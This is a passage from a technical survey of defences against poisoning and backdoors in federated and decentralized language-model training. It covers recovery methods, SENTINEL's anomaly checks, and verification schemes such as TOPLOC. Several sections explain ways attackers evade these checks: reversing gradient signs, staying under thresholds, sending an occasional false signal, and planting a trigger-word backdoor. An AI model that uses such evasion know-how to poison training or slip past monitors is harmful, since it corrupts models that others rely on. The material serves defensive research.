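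Wang and colleagues propose UnlearnGuard, a defence that accepts an estimated update only if it fits the client's stored updates from the last few rounds, and otherwise asks the client for a real one. The version in the table compares directions and resets the update's length to a typical past value. Its theorem gives the same bound as FedRecover's and also assumes that the server has identified every attacker, so it doesn't cover the attack that UnlearnGuard is meant to stop. The evidence for protection against that attack comes from experiments, all on MNIST.

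### Faster repairs

FedRecover reduces the clients' work, but it isn't necessarily faster than ordinary retraining. Estimating updates for a whole model is demanding, and two later comparisons found that either each round or the whole repair took longer.

In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) store less and start the repair from a later model. Their method, Crab, selects the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and stores updates from the 70% of clients in each whose updates were most in line with the overall change, which amounts to 42% of the full record. Once the attackers are identified, the server returns to the latest stored model on which the attackers had little influence. The honest clients then compute new updates, and the server rescales these to the lengths of the old ones while keeping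 their new directions.

When half of the clients had planted a backdoor in an MNIST model, its accuracy fell to 47%. Crab restored it to 88%, compared with 93% for retraining. The word "certified" in the paper's title overstates what the theorem proves, because the theorem only compares Crab with retraining that starts from the same stored model. It doesn't account for any poison already in that model.

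*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAUN, a method that starts from the poisoned model instead of going back to an earlier one. It needs only the attackers' last ten updates and a small clean dataset. The server averages each attacker's updates and uses the clean data to find a direction close to that average that would do even more harm. It cancels this direction in the model over about ten rounds while the honest clients continue training. Ordinary training then completes the repair.

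They compared the methods on MNIST after six of 20 clients had reduced accuracy to 70%.

| Method | Accuracy after repair | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 97.8% | 406 |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 |
| Crab | 93.6% | 376 |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 124 |

FAUN's speed depends on the attackers pushing in a consistent direction until the end. If they had stopped earlier, their last ten updates would contain little information about the damage. Zhao and colleagues also give no bound on the distance between the repaired model and a retrained one. *FedUP* (2025) instead prunes specific connections in the poisoned network. In its tests, this worked about as well as retraining, even when almost half of the clients were malicious.

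### The price of investigating later

Tracing and repair can begin only after somebody notices the model's mistake. A model with a backdoor can pass every routine test and do harm for months. Repair also requires that the honest clients are still available to help, which is more likely if they are hospitals than if they are phones.

The server has to start storing updates before it knows whether it will need them. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that tracing methods for federated learning typically depend on such records and so don't carry over to code-completion models, whose developers don't keep gradients. FLForensics needed 3 to 22 gigabytes of storage in its tests. FedRecover, which needs the updates from every round, used up to 200 gigabytes for small models. For a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, Cao and colleagues estimate 100 terabytes with ResNet-20,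 an image classifier with roughly 270,000 parameters. A model with a billion parameters would need about 400 petabytes.

The records are also a privacy risk, because an attacker who breaks into the server after training could read every stored update and try to reconstruct the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation, as in Flamingo and Armadillo, would remove this risk but also make the investigation impossible.

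## SENTINEL: checking workers that each hold part of a language model

Defences that compare, repeat or store updates are designed for participants who can each train the whole model, but a large language model may not fit on a volunteer's machine. Covenant-72B required at least eight high-end processors per participant, so someone with one graphics card could join a project like this only if the project split the model into parts. Each worker then holds a few layers and sends its intermediate results to other workers.

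SENTINEL, which Pluralis Research published in March 2026, checks these intermediate results for suspicious ones and bans workers that keep sending them. It also aims to limit the harm from attackers it misses. Like FLDetector, it relies on statistics and can flag honest workers by mistake.

### Training in a pipeline

Pipeline-parallel training divides a model's layers into consecutive stages and gives each stage to a different worker. In the forward pass, the first worker turns a batch of text into numbers, called activations, and sends them to the second. Each worker applies its layers and passes on the result, until the last one computes the loss. In the backward pass, each worker receives the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it sent, uses it to compute the gradient for its parameters, and sends a gradient back to the worker before it.

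Several workers usually hold copies of the same stage and process different batches. They average their parameter gradients so that the copies stay identical.

Suppose three workers each hold one stage of a model, and the stages multiply their input by 2, 3 and 1. An input of 1 becomes 2, then 6, then 6 again. If the correct output is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 3 for the first worker's parameter and 6 for the third's. If the second worker sends −6 instead of 6, the output becomes −6 and the two gradients become −33 and 66. The other two workers calculated correctly, but their updates are badly wrong.

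### Why robust averaging does not protect the pipeline

A rule such as Krum might exclude the update of 66, but that would penalise an honest worker. The rule would also fail if most batches had passed through an attacker. If one worker in eight is malicious in each of 13 stages and every batch takes a random route, only (7/8)¹³ of the batches, or 18%, avoid all the attackers. A false activation corrupts the parameter gradients along the whole route, so about 82% of the gradients in each stage are corrupt, even though 87.5% of the workers are honest.

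Taking the median of the activations wouldn't work either, because workers in the same stage process different texts, and the next worker needs the activations for one particular text.

Giving every worker a partner that repeats its work would expose any false signal, but *SENTINEL* estimates that this would halve the training speed, from about 13,000 to 6,500 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. SENTINEL doesn't repeat any work, but it doesn't check the parameter gradients that workers average within a stage, so a complete defence would still need a robust rule for combining them.

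### How SENTINEL judges a signal

Trusted machines called verifiers relay all signals between stages. For each stage, they follow five steps, once for activations and once for the gradients sent back.

1. The verifier keeps a running average m of the workers' signals. In each step, it updates m ← βm + (1−β)h̄, where h̄ is the average of the current signals. In the main tests, β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients.
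2. It measures each signal's distance from m in four ways: the average absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling both, the share of numbers with opposite signs, and the difference between the two distributions of values.
3. It flags the signal if any of the four distances d satisfies |d − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁). Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the quartiles of recent normal distances. In the main tests, k starts at 1.5 for activations and 3 for gradients.
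4. If it flags an activation, it warns the verifiers further along, which mark any anomalies in the same batch as "tainted by upstream". In the backward pass, the affected workers receive the running average of past gradients instead of the real gradient.
5. It adds one to the worker's violation counter and bans the worker when the counter reaches five. A deviation 100 times above the threshold leads to an immediate ban. After 100 clean steps in a row, the counter falls by one.

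The running average gives a steadier reference than the current signals alone. When the experimenters removed it and attackers sent old activations, only 23% of the banned workers were malicious. Roughly a quarter of all workers were malicious, so banning workers at random would have been about as accurate. An attacker could try to shift the average in a chosen direction, but it controls only some of the signals being averaged. SENTINEL caught every attacker in a test of this strategy.

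With four measures, the verifier has four chances to flag an honest worker by mistake. Even so, in a test with mixed attacks, 84% of the workers it banned were malicious when it used all four measures, compared with 40–75% when it used only one. One likely reason is that missed attacks distort the running average, which makes honest signals look abnormal.

The verifier flags distances that are too small as well as those that are too large. If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, it accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. A lazy worker that sent the running average would have a distance of zero and be flagged. The verifier raises k when it has flagged too many recent distances and lowers it when it has flagged very few. With a larger k, it flags fewer honest workers, but attackers can deviate further without being flagged. If the verifier flags more than half of a stage at once,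 it assumes that the training has changed and treats the signals as normal.

The violation counter tolerates false alarms only if they are rare. If false alarms occur independently, an honest worker that the verifier flags in 1% of steps will be banned after about 900 steps on average. At 0.1%, a ban would take millions of steps. Because the counter tolerates rare violations, an attacker can also send one moderately false signal every 101 steps without ever being banned, although the verifier still flags each one and withholds the real gradient.

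### When honest workers inherit the blame

Without the warnings in step 4, an attacker in the third stage could make honest workers in every later stage look guilty. The warnings prevent this, but they also let a second attacker on the same route go unchecked for that batch.

They help only if the verifier detects the attack where it starts. Suppose an attacker's deviation is 0.9 times the threshold, and the next stage amplifies it by 20%. The deviation is then 1.08 times the threshold, so the verifier flags the honest worker in that stage.

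Random routing increases this danger. *SENTINEL* also tests the method on SWARM, which sends each batch to whichever workers are available, so an undetected attacker can, over time, send false signals to many verifiers and distort all their running averages. The verifiers might then flag every honest worker in the attacker's stage as malicious.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem makes no promise to catch every attacker, nor does it limit false accusations. It concerns attackers who stay below a fixed threshold τ, and gives this bound on the average squared gradient over T steps:

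(L₀ − L*)/(αT) + (C₂ζ² + Dσ²)/α,  with ζ = γGτ / (L_Ω(1+γ)).

L₀ is the initial loss, L* is a lower bound on the loss, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and α, C₂ and D depend on the training settings. γ is the share of malicious workers in a stage, which must be below half. G is the maximum factor by which the rest of the model can amplify a change in the activations, and L_Ω limits how quickly the distance measure responds to such a change.

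The first term vanishes as training continues, but the error from undetected attackers remains. A stricter threshold shrinks this error, but it may still be large in a deep model because G is the product of the amplification factors of all later stages. If 13 stages each amplify a change up to 1.5 times, together they can amplify it almost 200 times.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that an alteration changes the distance measure by at most L_Ω(1+γ) times the alteration's size, so a small enough alteration will escape detection. The theorem needs the converse, that any alteration which escapes detection is small. That doesn't follow, because an attacker might make a large alteration that barely changes the distance measure.

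Reversing the sign of a gradient is probably such a change. If the running average is near 0 and the honest gradient is 2, an attacker can send −2, which is about as far from the average even though it differs from the honest gradient by 4.

### Which attacks it caught

The main tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, split into 16 stages across 128 workers. Two of the eight workers in each middle stage were malicious. All workers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, and then the malicious ones began attacking in groups of about six.

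F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of banned workers who were malicious, and recall, the share of attackers caught. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and reaches 100% only if the verifiers ban every attacker and nobody else. The table gives F1 in percent, followed by the final loss without and with SENTINEL. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82.

| Attack | Activations: F1 | Activations: loss | Gradients: F1 | Gradients: loss |
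|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send only zeros | 100 | 11.76 → 3.81 | 100 | 3.94 → 3.83 |
| Send random values | 100 | 7.78 → 3.83 | 100 | 9.60 → 3.82 |
| Reverse the signal | 100 | 4.11 → 3.82 | 0 | 3.89 → 3.89 |
| Flip 1% of the signs | 100 | 4.67 → 3.83 | 0 | 3.98 → 3.99 |
| Send signals 100 steps old | 94 | 7.68 → 3.84 | 100 | 10.16 → 3.83 |
| Add noise | 88 | 3.89 → 3.83 | 100 | 10.81 → 3.83 |
| Hide within the normal spread | 100 | 7.68 → 3.83 | 88 | 4.18 → 3.94 |

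Across more than 75 set-ups, the attacks that did the most damage were usually the easiest to detect. Undetected sign flips did more than the negligible harm that *SENTINEL* attributes to undetected attacks. At a loss of 3.99, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 54 equally likely ones, compared with 46 at a loss of 3.82.

The largest model had four billion parameters and was trained by 176 workers. Under mixed attacks on activations, 95% of the banned workers were malicious, but the verifiers caught only 69% of the attackers, giving an F1 score of 80%. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. This run covered about half a billion tokens, while Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion.

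SENTINEL did worse in a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. When attackers sent old activations, the verifiers caught every attacker, but 62.5% of the workers they banned were honest. Honest workers also made up 62.5% of each attacked stage, so banning everyone in those stages would have been just as accurate.

Most of these tests simulated the workers on a few machines. The SWARM test used 128 separate cloud machines and a 0.6-billion-parameter model. In that test, SENTINEL banned no honest workers and caught 67–75% of the attackers, which was enough to prevent the attacks from disrupting training, as they did without it.

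### Who has to be honest

SENTINEL needs training to start without attackers because its verifiers must first learn what normal signals look like. When the verifiers began checking earlier in training, they still caught most attackers but falsely accused many honest workers. *SENTINEL* suggests that the project's owner first train the model on its own machines. For a model with 40 stages, the owner could run one copy of each stage and later admit 280 volunteers, who would make up 87.5% of the workers.

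SENTINEL requires every worker in the first stage and the last two stages to be trusted throughout training. A first-stage worker could alter the text before anyone checks it, and a last-stage worker could compute the loss with false labels. In the main tests, this meant trusting 24 of the 128 workers.

The verifiers must be honest too, but they don't need graphics processors. *SENTINEL* puts their cost at about $0.15 an hour each, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

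The hardest condition to guarantee is an honest majority in every stage. If there are p stages with d workers each, and the project assigns workers at random, the condition holds with a probability of at least 1 − ε as long as the number of attackers is at most

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

For 16 stages of eight workers each and ε = 5%, this number is negative, so the result gives no guarantee at the scale of the main tests. With 16 workers per stage, the result allows 19 attackers among 256 workers, and with 100 per stage, it allows 528 among 1,600.

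The formula is cautious, but the risk is still high. If each worker has a 25% chance of being malicious, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of 13 stages with eight workers each will lack an honest majority. The tests avoided this by placing the same number of attackers in every stage.

An owner can make an honest majority easier to achieve by supplying many of the workers itself, but this leaves less of the work to outside contributors. In a dashboard snapshot from Pluralis-8B, a training run on the Agora network, Pluralis operated 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%.

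### What open training runs check

Other projects avoid some of these problems by giving outsiders work that is easier to check. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Strangers' machines only generated answers to mathematics and programming problems. A trusted cluster used the answers to update the model, so no outsider sent a gradient.

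The project used TOPLOC to check that workers had run the right model. While writing an answer, a worker records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then feeds the finished answer through the model and compares the resulting states with the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times as fast as writing the answer, because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. The comparison tolerates rounding differences between processors, and recording the fingerprints slowed workers by about 1%.

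Validators checked random samples of the submissions. They also checked whether a worker had used the assigned problems, stopped an answer early to save effort, or let a smaller model write it. A failed check led to a penalty and expulsion. However, workers ran the tests on their own code, and the listed checks only required a reported reward to fall within set bounds. A worker that reported success for a faulty program might therefore pass.

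Templar's scoring system, which Covenant-72B used, measures whether an update lowers the loss rather than whether the worker followed instructions. Scores vary greatly from round to round, so the validator in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* keeps a long-term ranking, as in competitive games. It also runs checks that take little compute to catch late or badly formatted updates and participants whose copy of the model is out of date. Each failed check cuts part of a participant's score by a quarter.

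In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the average included updates from the 15 highest-ranked participants, but validators tested only five updates per round for their effect on the loss. Most updates therefore entered the average because of their senders' past scores. The paper acknowledges that a participant could send one harmful update before its score falls, and that some malicious behaviour may not affect the score at all. Rescaling the updates limits the damage from any single one.

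A checker can recompute a worker's results in a pipeline if it receives the same inputs as the worker. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes that validators secretly rerun part of a randomly chosen worker's training and test whether the results are similar. An honest worker passes even if an attacker corrupted its inputs, because the validator uses the same inputs. This avoids SENTINEL's problem of blaming honest workers for corrupted inputs, but validators have to repeat the work and observe only a few workers at a time.

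Quinque and colleagues also suggest using random routes to find the source of an error. Suppose each stage has five workers, the normal loss is 4.5, and one attacker raises the loss by 10% on every batch it processes. The attacker's batches then have an average loss of 4.95. Honest workers in other stages receive one corrupted batch in five, so their average is 4.59. Honest workers in the attacker's own stage never share a batch with it, so their average stays at 4.5. Over enough batches, the attacker's average is noticeably higher than the other workers'. The evidence for this method comes from a toy simulation, and the first release of the system did not include the method.

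None of these checks is designed to find backdoors, which *SENTINEL* also leaves out of scope. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) addresses one kind, in which a secret word makes a model refuse harmless requests. Each participant tests its neighbours' models with specially designed prompts, and participants who received the same model share their findings. In tests with 16 participants, this reduced the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, while rejecting at most 4.7% of honest updates. The method needs an honest majority among each participant's neighbours, and every participant must be able to run the complete model, which a pipeline worker can't do. The trusted machines could test the assembled model, but if they found a backdoor, they wouldn't know which worker had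 planted it.
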